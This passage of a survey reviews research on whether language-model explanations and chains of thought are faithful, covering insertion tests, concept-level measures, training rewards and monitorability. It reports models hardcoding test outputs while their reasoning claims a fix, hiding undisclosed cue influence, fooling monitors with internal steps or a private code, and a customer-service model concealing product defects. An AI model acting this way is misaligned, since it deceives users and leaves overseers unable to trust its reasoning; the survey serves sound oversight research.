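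However, *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out a serious flaw in this test. A model can pass perfectly by repeating the whole question as its explanation, because it will then mention every inserted word, but a reader can't learn from that which words mattered. The test also treats influence as all or nothing. An insertion that moves the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% may count as influential, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not.

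### Correlating mention with influence

Siegel and colleagues repaired both problems by asking whether explanations mention influential insertions more often than uninfluential ones. They first measured how far an insertion shifts the model's answers, using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

Here $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after the insertion. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model moves entirely from one answer to another. In the invented example, the professor's opinion raises the share of B answers from 20% to 90%, so the distance is 0.7 if no other answer also becomes more likely.

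They then computed the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. This measure, the Correlational Counterfactual Test, can give quite different results from the original test. Llama 2 70B left out the answer-changing word in 29% of cases on the sentence pairs and 24% on a set of common-sense questions, so the common-sense explanations look slightly better. But the correlation was 0.41 on the sentence pairs and only 0.08 on the common-sense questions. The common-sense explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most insertions, influential or not.

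Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities that this version needs. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore replaced the distance with a yes-or-no measure of whether the answer changed. The correlation between two yes-or-no variables is called the phi coefficient, and one can compute it from a table with four cells. Suppose a researcher makes 100 insertions, with these results:

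| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the answer | 30 | 20 |
| Insertion didn't change the answer | 10 | 40 |

To get phi, multiply the two cells in which mention and influence agree, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

$$\phi = \frac{30 \times 40 - 20 \times 10}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 40 \times 60}} = \frac{1000}{2449} \approx 0.41$$

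The original test uses only the top row and gives a score of 30 out of 50, or 60%. A model that repeated every question would raise that score to 100%. Its phi would be 0/0, because mentions would no longer vary, and researchers count this as zero. Siegel and colleagues also proved more generally that a model whose mentions carry no information about influence can still get a perfect score on the original test, but its expected score on either correlational test is at most zero. In their experiments, the original test explained 9% of the variance in the correlational test based on probabilities, while phi explained 92%, so little is lost by ignoring the probabilities.

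Phi has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on how many of the insertions are influential. Let $t$ be the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, $f$ the share of uninfluential ones that they mention, and $k$ the ratio of influential to uninfluential insertions. Then

$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(t-f)}{\sqrt{(tk+f)\,\big((1-t)k+(1-f)\big)}}$$

In the table, $t$ is 0.6, $f$ is 0.2 and $k$ is 1. If $t$ and $f$ stay the same but only 1.4% of insertions change the answer, as happened with Qwen 2.5 72B on one task, phi falls from 0.41 to about 0.12, although the explanations separate influential words from the rest exactly as well. When influential insertions are this rare, short explanations also tend to get a higher phi, because most of the extra words that a longer explanation mentions didn't matter. Telling Qwen to be concise did raise its score. Phi scores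 from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

Siegel and colleagues instead ask a model for explanations of five lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and record $t$ and $f$ for each. They plot these pairs and measure the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for uninformative explanations and 1 for perfect ones. The share of insertions that matter doesn't affect this area. With the rates in the table and a single length of explanation, the area is 0.70 whether half the insertions matter or 1.4% do.

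On this measure, larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in the same family, and faithfulness also rose with task accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar trend on a related test, in which a model must edit an input so that its own answer changes. The correlation between model size and success rate was 0.87.

These results don't show that scale will solve the problem, because the larger models' edits also overlapped more with the reasons that people give. As Siegel and colleagues explain, a capable model will probably answer a common-sense question for reasons that a person would find sensible. If it has simply learned to write sensible explanations, they will often be true by coincidence. They would be false when the model's real reasons are ones that people would object to, which is when oversight matters most.

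### From words to concepts

People want to know whether something like the applicant's gender or the patient's blood pressure affected an answer, and rarely whether an adverb did. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) applied the interventionist criterion to such concepts.

In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chooses between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited age, personality and skills, but never gender. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If age, personality and skills had determined its choice, GPT-3.5 would still have preferred the 26-year-old. Instead it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and again never mentioned gender.

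Matton and colleagues give each concept in a question two scores. The first is its causal effect, which measures how much the model's answers change when the concept changes:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original question, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the same question with the concept's value changed from $c$ to $c'$, and $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. For gender in the nursing example, the percentages above give 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42.

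The second score is the explanation-implied effect, which is how often the model's explanations say or imply that the concept influenced the answer:

$$\text{EE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}} P(C \in E \mid x_{c \to c'})$$

$E$ is the set of concepts that an explanation presents as influential, and this average also includes the original question. The average is 0 for gender in the nursing example. Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across all concepts in a question. A model does well if it often cites the concepts with large effects and rarely cites the others.

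To estimate all this, the researchers had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, rewrite the question with one concept altered or removed, and judge which concepts each explanation presented as influential. They collected 50 responses to every version. The model under test may answer the same question differently each time, so comparing the distributions of answers is better than checking whether a single answer changed.

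They tested three models, all now old, on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams:

| Model | Faithfulness, social-bias questions | Faithfulness, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The oldest and weakest model scores highest, which seems to contradict the trend with size, but the estimates are very uncertain because there are so few questions. On the social-bias questions, the 90% interval is 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o, so I wouldn't conclude much from the ranking.

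The individual cases are more informative than the scores. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, and the low-income man asks for help with the measurements. The model is then asked which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always replied that it could not tell because the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help, though the situation was no less ambiguous. Wealth had by far the largest causal effect of any concept in the question (0.64), but the explanations never gave it as a reason. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid judgements when a question mentions social identity. This may be good behaviour, but the explanations hide the reason for it.

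GPT-3.5's omission on the same question was worse. When the researchers swapped the two men's wealth, making the man who asked for help the rich one, the model became more than twice as likely to call him incompetent. Its explanations did not mention this either, yet it scored 0.72 on the question, the highest of the three models, because it cited the men's behaviour, which also affected its answer. A model can therefore have a high correlation and still omit an important influence, and Matton and colleagues sensibly recommend checking which concepts a model omits as well as its score.

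On one of the medical questions, about a teenager who collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's answers depended most on the patient's mental state on arrival (an effect of 0.32). Its explanations never cited this, but always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor who read these explanations would have checked the wrong part of the record.

### Rewarding a mention when the factor mattered

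The correlational test suggests an obvious training reward, which Cheah and colleagues used. An explanation earns the reward if it mentions an insertion that influenced the answer or leaves out one that didn't. In the table of 100 insertions above, 70 explanations would earn it. The training questions have to be balanced, though. If only 1.4% of insertions were influential, a model that never mentioned them would earn the reward 98.6% of the time. Cheah and colleagues chose their questions so that half the insertions were influential, so a model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, earns the reward only half the time.

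They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on two kinds of insertion: a random adjective or adverb, and a remark that always favoured a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". For each question, the model wrote 16 explanations of an answer that was already fixed, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The table gives phi for each model on the kind of insertion it trained on, first for new questions from the training tasks and then for two tasks left out of training.

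| Model and insertion | Training tasks, before | Training tasks, after | Held-out tasks, before | Held-out tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |

The gains on the training tasks are large. Cheah and colleagues say the skill also generalizes well to held-out tasks, citing the score of 0.691. But that is one of four results, and it is oddly higher than the same model's score on its training tasks. For random words, hardly anything carried over.

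Transfer from one kind of insertion to the other was also weak. Cheah and colleagues report that Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, and they take this as a hint that it had learned a general rule about disclosing influences. But in their results table, 0.178 is the score for training on opinions and testing on random words. Llama's score on opinions after training on random words was 0.057, barely above the 0.038 it started with. Qwen showed no real transfer in either direction on the training tasks. Whichever direction the 0.178 belongs to, a developer could not count on this training to cover an influence that it didn't include.

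The models that Cheah and colleagues trained by supervised fine-tuning could detect influences but struggled to mention them. In their free explanations, they often wrote that the word had not affected the decision. It is a little uncertain how well they had learned to detect influence, because the paper's text gives identical scores for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on opinions, while its tables give different ones. But both show a big improvement in detection, so the models' failure to disclose influences isn't only due to a failure to detect them.

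Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways of gaming the reward. A model might copy large parts of the prompt into its explanation to be sure of mentioning the insertion. They measured how many words each explanation shared with the prompt and found no significant increase. A model might also write as little as possible to avoid mentioning something that didn't matter. Explanations did become shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Cheah and colleagues call this a "risk-averse" strategy and admit that it may leave human overseers with less context. I think it is a mild form of gaming, since a model can get half the cases right by saying less about everything.

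Another problem is that Cheah and colleagues computed their labels only once, from the model before training, despite warning against reusing old labels. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the models' answers drifting towards the old labels, but they didn't measure the drift. Recomputing the labels at every step would fix this but require more computation.

### Training on one-word explanations

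Doi and colleagues trained models to give much more restricted explanations, based on the single most influential word in a text. The model either names the word, rewrites the text with the word blanked out, or replaces the word so that the model's own answer should change, for instance by turning "I hate waking up early" into "I love waking up early". In all three cases, an explanation passes if the corresponding edit changes the answer.

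Training helped in most of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. The biggest gain was for a 13-billion-parameter model that had to rewrite news headlines so that it would assign them to a different topic. Its success rate rose from 5% to 42%. There were exceptions, such as a smaller model that got worse at naming the decisive word in headlines (25% to 20%). Training the models on the correct classifications instead brought little or no improvement, so getting better at the task doesn't explain the gains.

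Learning one style often helped with the others. A model trained only to name the decisive word also became better at removing or replacing it, which suggests that it learned something about which words matter, not just a format. Transfer to other tasks was less reliable. After training on sentiment, the larger model's score for naming words rose by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 on headlines, but the other two styles did not transfer well.

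Doi and colleagues found that the model named different words for different tasks, such as "hate" and "can't" for sentiment and "Iraq" and "Google" for headlines, so it wasn't just repeating a fixed list. But anyone who knows the task could guess that "Iraq" matters to the topic of a headline, so the result doesn't show that the model's explanations were based on its own behaviour.

There is little doubt about what a one-word explanation means, but one word is too short for many real decisions, where several words matter together. When the researchers allowed any number of words, the larger model's score for naming the words that mattered on the sentiment task still rose from 23% to 44%. Longer lists can pass more easily, since removing more words is more likely to change an answer. But for this style of explanation, the improvement also held when the researchers compared explanations with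 the same number of words.

### Is the edit a fair test?

One objection is that many of these edits produce text no one would write. One of Cheah and colleagues' questions offers the option to "give directions in an tutorially organized fashion". If a model then avoids this option, the cause may be the strangeness of the sentence rather than the meaning of "tutorially". Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged that an insertion might shift a model's attention to other parts of the text, but they assumed this was rare and left it for others to investigate.

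In 2024, Siegel and colleagues used a language model to filter the insertions, keeping the 20% that made the most sense. By 2025 they had found that many of these were still highly unnatural, and kept only 5%. Even a natural word can spoil a question. If the task is to find the one sentence that violates common sense, inserting a word can leave two such sentences or none.

I am only half convinced that a faithful explanation should mention any insertion that changed the answer, by whatever route. If a model explains that the second option no longer makes sense, it may have given the true reason, but it will still score worse on the test for not repeating the word "tutorially". Ordinary edits can also have strange effects, though. Qwen 2.5 72B was given a description of a man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and was 99.8% confident that this left open whether the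 man was outdoors. When the building became a "greyish building", the model was 93.8% confident that he was outdoors. It explained that he was sweeping the ground, which was just as true before the edit. No reader would guess that "greyish" mattered, so the explanation should have disclosed it.

Editing concepts instead of words gives more natural text but makes it harder to keep the rest of the question fixed. Concepts in a real question often occur together, and Matton and colleagues concede that their method sometimes fails in such cases. For example, a model can infer something about a patient's diagnosis from her refusal of food, even after an editor has removed the diagnosis. GPT-4o also made some mistakes in its edits.

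These tests also change one factor at a time. If two reasons would each have been enough for the answer, removing either one changes nothing, and the test treats both as irrelevant. The word-insertion tests check only the planted word, so an explanation that mentions it and then adds five false reasons gets full marks. Matton and colleagues' method handles this better because it scores every concept in the question, so it penalizes an explanation for citing concepts that had no effect.

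The most important objection for training is that an explanation can mention a factor without saying that it made a difference. Siegel and colleagues' tests and Cheah and colleagues' reward are both based on whether the explanation contains the inserted word or a close variant. An explanation would therefore count as mentioning the word even if it called the word irrelevant, but not if it used a synonym instead.

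One of Cheah and colleagues' own examples shows how this can go wrong. Qwen had to say whether a description of a cyclist riding down a road implied that he was fixing his bike. It answered no. When the prompt added that a colleague favoured option C, "Maybe", it switched to C. Before training, it didn't mention the colleague in its explanation. After training, it argued from the description in much the same way and then added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This explanation earned the full reward. But a reader would think the model had worked out the answer itself and found that the colleague agreed, when it would have answered differently without the colleague's remark.

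A better reward would require the explanation to say that the remark influenced the answer. A person or a model then has to judge what the explanation implies, which is much harder than searching for a word. Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o for this. Siegel and colleagues also tried using language models to judge mentions, but their early results suggested that this could introduce errors, and they went back to matching words.

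## Faithful if the written reasoning produces the answer

Experimenters can insert a word into a question to test whether a model's explanation identifies what influenced its answer. When the explanation is a chain of thought, they can also edit it and see whether the answer changes.

Siegel and colleagues use this difference to separate two properties. Explanatory faithfulness, which their own tests measure, means that the explanation reflects how the model reached its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend causally on the written reasoning, so only text written before the answer can have it. They recommend measuring the two separately. Capable models may solve more and more tasks without writing anything down, and a model might also use words in ways people don't, so that its reasoning produces the answer but doesn't inform a reader.

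### Cutting the reasoning short and planting mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter chat model after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. If the answer is already settled after one sentence, the later sentences didn't affect it. Having the full reasoning instead of none changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

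Lanham and colleagues also had another model add a mistake to one sentence of the reasoning, then let the original model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model's answer changed too. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The researchers describe this as picking the closest option, though 7.2% is slightly closer.

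On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion did. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning. Siegel and colleagues later found that larger models show more explanatory faithfulness. The two results are compatible, since a larger model may need its written reasoning less and still be better at naming what influenced it.

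Newer models still sometimes write out reasoning after they have settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the point at which nine open-weight models settled on an answer internally with the point at which their text reached it. In the most common mismatch, the model had already settled on its answer but kept reasoning.

However, the planted-mistake test is ambiguous when the model still gives its original answer. The model may have ignored the mistake, or it may have noticed and corrected it, in which case it has clearly used the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) used a language-model judge to classify 21,238 continuations by Gemma 2 9B. The judge labelled 45% as ignoring the mistake, 27% as correcting it and 28% as following it to a wrong answer. Two human annotators thought that the model had actually ignored the mistake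 in many of the supposed corrections. The judge and the annotators could agree on which answers were wrong, but it was much harder to tell how the model had reached the right ones.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

A more general framework comes from Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (a different Jia). They call the prompt $P$, the reasoning $C$ and the answer $A$. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt matters to the answer reaches it through the reasoning, along the path $P \to C \to A$. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a shortcut, $P \to A$. They set three conditions:

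| Condition | Formal version | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $H(A \mid C)$ is low | Someone who has read only the reasoning is left with little uncertainty about the answer |
| Completeness | $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$ | For someone who has read the reasoning, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer |
| Necessity | $A$ depends causally on $C$ | Changing the reasoning changes the answer |

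$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

The invented model from earlier answers B in 27 of 30 runs when the prompt includes a professor's opinion, and in 6 of 30 runs when it doesn't. Suppose its reasoning is the same noncommittal list of facts every time. That reasoning is neither sufficient nor complete. The answer is B in 33 of the 60 runs, so someone who reads only the list has 0.99 bits of uncertainty about whether the answer is B, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Learning whether the prompt included the opinion lowers this to about 0.60 bits, so $I(P;A \mid C)$ is about 0.4 bits.

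Suppose the reasoning always argues for the option the model is about to choose, and ends by naming it. This reasoning is sufficient, because anyone who reads it knows the answer. It is also complete, even though it never mentions the professor, because knowing about the professor would tell the reader nothing more about the answer. But it may not be necessary. If an experimenter replaces the argument for B with an argument for C and the model still answers B, the text did not affect the answer.

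Written reasoning can also be necessary but incomplete. Suppose that after the same replacement, the model answers B in half the runs that include the professor's opinion and in none that omit it. The text clearly affects the answer, but the opinion also affects it directly.

Jia and colleagues describe the three conditions as logically independent, which is not quite right. By definition,

$$I(P;A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C) \le H(A \mid C)$$

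so reasoning that leaves no uncertainty about the answer is automatically complete. Necessity is the condition that an experimenter can't check by reading transcripts, however many there are.

To estimate sufficiency, Jia and colleagues measured how uncertain a separate reference model was about the answer after reading the reasoning. For the other two conditions they relied mainly on gradients, which measure how strongly the model's answer responds to a tiny change in each word's internal representation, because some of their alternative measures had misbehaved in validation. If $g_t$ is the size of this response for word $t$, then the share that falls on the prompt indicates a shortcut and the share that falls on the reasoning indicates necessity:

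$$\text{shortcut} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

### Changing the update and leaving the reward alone

Cheah and colleagues trained models by rewarding good explanations. Jia and colleagues instead rewarded only the final output and changed how the model learns from that reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that copies a professor's guess earns the reward whenever the guess is right, which strengthens the copying.

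A language model draws on earlier words through connections called attention, and copying relies on the connections from the answer back to the prompt. Jia and colleagues tried four ways of weakening this route while the weights are being adjusted:

- The update mask cuts the connections from the answer to the prompt when training recomputes how likely each response is. The answer then has to draw on the reasoning.
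- The gradient mask leaves the computation as it is but blocks the learning signal along those connections, so training can't directly strengthen them.
- The chain-of-thought gradient lets only the positions of the reasoning text contribute directly to the change in weights.
- Adversarial perturbation distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt and then trains the model with the distortion in place. The distortion is $\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)$, a small step in the direction that most increases the training loss $L$. Since the prompt has become unreliable, the model should learn to lean on its reasoning.

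The model still sees the whole prompt whenever it writes a response, both during training and afterwards.

The first experiment gave Gemma 3 1B arithmetic problems with the cue "A Stanford professor guessed" and a number. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. Under ordinary training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, but its reasoning seldom contained the guessed number. All four methods substantially raised the share of reasoning texts that contained the guessed number. The chain-of-thought gradient also led to many more correct answers when the guess was wrong.

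Finding the guessed number in the reasoning is weak evidence that the model disclosed the guess, because a model that solves the problem properly will write the same number when the guess is right. Jia and colleagues also ran a more convincing test, in which they changed the guess either in the prompt or in the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. With ordinary training, the prompt increasingly outweighed the reasoning. With the chain-of-thought gradient and the two masks, the reasoning had about as much influence as the prompt, or more. Adversarial perturbation helped less consistently.

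In the second experiment, Gemma 3 4B had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing visible tests. It soon passed nearly all of them but only about 32% of a hidden set, because it often wrote a lookup table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. The table almost never appeared in the model's reasoning after ordinary training or with the gradient mask. It appeared much more often with the other three methods, most steadily with the chain-of-thought gradient, but none of them stopped the cheating. The results for a 12-billion-parameter model were similar.

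In these cases, the written reasoning does not fully admit what the model is doing. In one example, the prompt told the model not to hardcode the tests. After adversarial training, its reasoning described what was wrong with the program and introduced a corrected version, but the code that followed was a lookup table. A monitor that can read code would catch this, but the text misdescribes what the code does.

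The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to cues absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary mathematics problems, then added wrong cues to 1,000 test problems. They compared only ordinary training and the chain-of-thought gradient, since the two masks need too much computation for long reasoning. The two models were equally accurate without cues and followed wrong cues about equally often. But among responses that followed a cue, disclosure became rarer over the course of ordinary training. With the chain-of-thought gradient, explicit disclosure held steady, and the disclosure rate under a looser measure rose to about 90%.

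This is the best result in the paper, because nobody told the trained model which influence to mention. It is less clear that weakening the route from prompt to answer makes reasoning readable in general. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found some evidence against this, though only correlational. Models whose reasoning was easier to monitor tended to pay more attention to the prompt when answering, and often less to the reasoning.

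### Rewarding informative reasoning

Completeness concerns what the prompt adds once someone has read the reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, train on the reverse quantity, $I(A; C \mid P)$, which is what the reasoning adds for someone who already knows the prompt. For each prompt the model makes 16 attempts, and attempt $i$ earns a reward based on

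$$\hat{I}_i = \log p(A_i \mid P, C_i) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} p(A_i \mid P, C_k)$$

The first term is high if the model's answer is likely after its own reasoning. The second is high if the same answer is likely after the reasoning from the other attempts. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.3 on average over all 16, the score is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If the reasoning makes no difference, the score is zero. The method also adjusts for the length of the answer and caps the reward. It in effect rewards necessity, because it swaps one piece of reasoning for another and checks the effect on the answer. It requires no planted cues, labels or simulator.

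They tested it on three tasks, each with a way to cheat. In a coding task, a program could pass by handling only the two visible tests. In a set of hard mathematics problems, the grader accepted any negative number. In the third task, the model had to translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and any statement that compiled earned the reward, even a trivial one. The models were Qwen2.5 7B and a coding version of it. Another copy of Qwen2.5 7B served as a monitor, which read the prompt and reasoning and judged whether the model was cheating.

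On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the model was rewarded only for its answers. Also rewarding the model for looking honest to the monitor lowered the monitor's accuracy on all three tasks. In one case, the model reasoned that half of a melting snowball remained but answered −50. Adding the information reward kept the monitor accurate. It also eliminated cheating on the coding task, prevented it on the mathematics problems and reduced it on the Lean task. On the snowball problem, the model now answered 1/2, which matched its reasoning, although the correct answer is 1/5.

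A language-model judge also scored, from 0 to 4, how fully the reasoning covered what was needed to reach the answer. Compared with training against the monitor alone, the information reward raised this score from 1.7 to 2.6 on the coding task and from 1.0 to 2.5 on the Lean task, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 on the mathematics problems.

In another version of the paper, Anwar and colleagues used the reward to repair models whose reasoning had already become uninformative, and penalized the models for changing their answers too much. They had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to reason briefly, which cut its median reasoning from 886 to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its coverage score, now on a scale from 0 to 1, also fell from 0.89 to 0.74. The repair raised coverage to 0.86 but lengthened the reasoning to 598 tokens, reversing more than half of the reduction.

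Their most striking repair was to a customer-service model that hid product defects and kept the concealment out of its reasoning. Before the repair, the model denied the defect in 76% of cases, and a monitor that read its reasoning was 73% accurate. Afterwards, the model never denied the defect and the monitor was 100% accurate. This is a very good outcome, but the training had changed the behaviour it was supposed to expose. The monitor's score is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning became more revealing, since a monitor that always guessed "honest" would also have scored 100%.

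An obvious way to game the reward is to repeat the answer in the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues found no such copying in their main experiments, so they told gpt-oss-120b that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of reasoning texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. They play this down because a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases and the estimated information rose only from 0.051 to 0.064. Copying also earns no reward when all 16 attempts reach the same answer, but such a large rise is still worrying.

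### True explanations that cause nothing

An explanation written after the answer cannot be causally faithful, but it may be true. If someone asks the invented model why it chose B and it replies that the professor's opinion swayed it, the reply is probably accurate for about 21 of the 27 runs, even though deleting it would not change any of the answers. Much of the training in this field, including that of Cheah and colleagues, aims to produce explanations of this kind.

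Lanham and colleagues accept the point. They write that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that other reasoning isn't guaranteed to be. They claim only that we have no strong reason to believe reasoning that doesn't affect the answer. So causal dependence can't be part of what it means for an explanation to be true. It is better understood as one reason to trust an explanation. When a model explains itself after answering, we need a different reason, such as its explanation passing tests in which researchers change the prompt.

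### Reasoning that omits its own causes

The opposite problem is more serious for oversight. Suppose the professor's opinion affects which facts the invented model writes down, and those facts then produce the answer. The reasoning is sufficient because it settles the answer, complete because the opinion affects the answer only through the reasoning, and necessary because different facts would have led to a different option. It meets all three conditions without mentioning the professor. A reader may therefore be unable to recognise the prompt's influence in the text, even when all of that influence passes through it, as completeness requires.

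Anwar and colleagues make a related point with a short equation. Let $Y$ be the thing a monitor wants to know about the answer, such as whether a program cheats. Then

$$I(A; C \mid P) = I(Y; C \mid P) + I(A; C \mid Y, P)$$

Training rewards the total on the left, but the monitor depends on the first term on the right. Reasoning that determines every detail of a program except whether it cheats can have a high total and still be useless to the monitor.

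The text may not even be readable. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B to solve simple equations while making a monitor believe it would get them wrong, and also gave it the information reward. One of the five runs developed a private code. It had by far the highest estimated information of any run, and its reasoning was incomprehensible to the monitor. (It also failed at the equations.)

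The usual reply is that a model can't easily leave steps out when it needs to write them down to do the task. The same experiment supports this. Without the information reward, the 3B model fooled the monitor by doing some steps internally instead of writing them, but its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%. Jia and Mu's results are also consistent with it. A planted mistake led Gemma 2 9B to a wrong answer in 4% of cases on easy school mathematics, 22% on general-knowledge questions and 41% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Some of that increase may be gullibility, since many of the planted sentences were confidently worded falsehoods, and a model is easier to mislead when it is unsure of the answer.

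But how much a model needs to write depends on the model. Qwen2.5 7B could leave out steps, solve the equations and fool the monitor almost every time. Harder tasks also don't always make a model rely more on its text. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two small models chains of facts to look up. They replaced the activations at one written step with those from a run in which that step had a different result. If the model was using the step, its answer should have changed to a particular new one. Qwen3 1.7B's answer changed this way 68% of the time with chains of two steps, but 30% with chains of six. For Qwen3 4B, the rate stayed between 75% and 79%.

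The reply also works better for some influences than for others. A model that needs to write out a long calculation can't easily leave out the middle, but it can follow a professor's opinion without writing anything down, because doing so involves no calculation. A cue that supplies the answer even removes the need for steps the model would otherwise have had to write out.

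## Faithful if it describes the internal computation

A model that follows a professor's opinion without writing anything down still has to process that opinion in its activations. The mechanistic criterion compares the explanation with this processing. The explanation that the model chose B because of the professor is faithful only if something inside the model represents the professor's opinion and this representation pushed the answer towards B.

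### What tests on outputs can miss

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that the usual tests of faithfulness don't measure faithfulness. The tests change a model's input or its written reasoning and check whether its outputs are still consistent with each other, a property they call self-consistency. A model can pass even if the process that writes the explanation has little in common with the process that chose the answer. They therefore consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

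Suppose someone asks two models which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. One model first retrieves the name Ingmar Bergman and then retrieves his country. The other has learned to associate *Persona* directly with Sweden. Both answer "Sweden", and both explain that the director was Ingmar Bergman, a Swede. Only the first model got its answer the way this explanation describes. Asking about a different film wouldn't tell the models apart, because both answers would change. A researcher can't delete Bergman from the question either, because the question never mentions him. The same problem arises when a model adds two numbers by one method and describes another. The difference can matter in practice, because if a developer edited what the models had stored about Bergman's nationality, only the first model's answer would change.

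Parcalabescu and Frank also point out that passing such a test is always provisional, because nobody may have found the edit that would make the model behave inconsistently. Their worst case is a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until it meets a trigger. They compare current tests to a police officer questioning a suspect for hours, and a test of the model's internals to a lie detector, which measures things like blood pressure that are hard to suppress. Lie detectors also make mistakes, and tests of a model's internals may too.

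They ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and got very different results, so the tests can't all be measuring the same property. On one task, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 100% on two of the tests and 0% on three others, because its answers hardly changed after the edits.

Still, the term "self-consistency" is a little unfair to the better tests, because they provide evidence about what causes a model's choices. If researchers swap the genders of two job applicants and the model's choice changes, an explanation that leaves out gender is incomplete, whatever the activations look like. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) similarly rejects a sharp contrast between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms, since behaviour is an important source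 of evidence about mechanisms. But changing the input mainly shows which parts of the input matter. It is much weaker evidence about the steps between input and output, and explanations often make claims about those steps.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, partly tests whether an explanation describes the internal computation. It estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then scores how similar the two patterns are. They concede that it still measures self-consistency. It could also penalize a true explanation, which may have to draw on words that played no part in the answer.

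### Encoded and used

An explanation matches the activations only if the model encodes what the explanation mentions and this encoding helps cause the output. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that learns to read information from activations, to test whether a model encodes something. A probe could probably tell whether a prompt had mentioned a professor, but this would be unsurprising, since the word is in the prompt. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores the information the probe reads.

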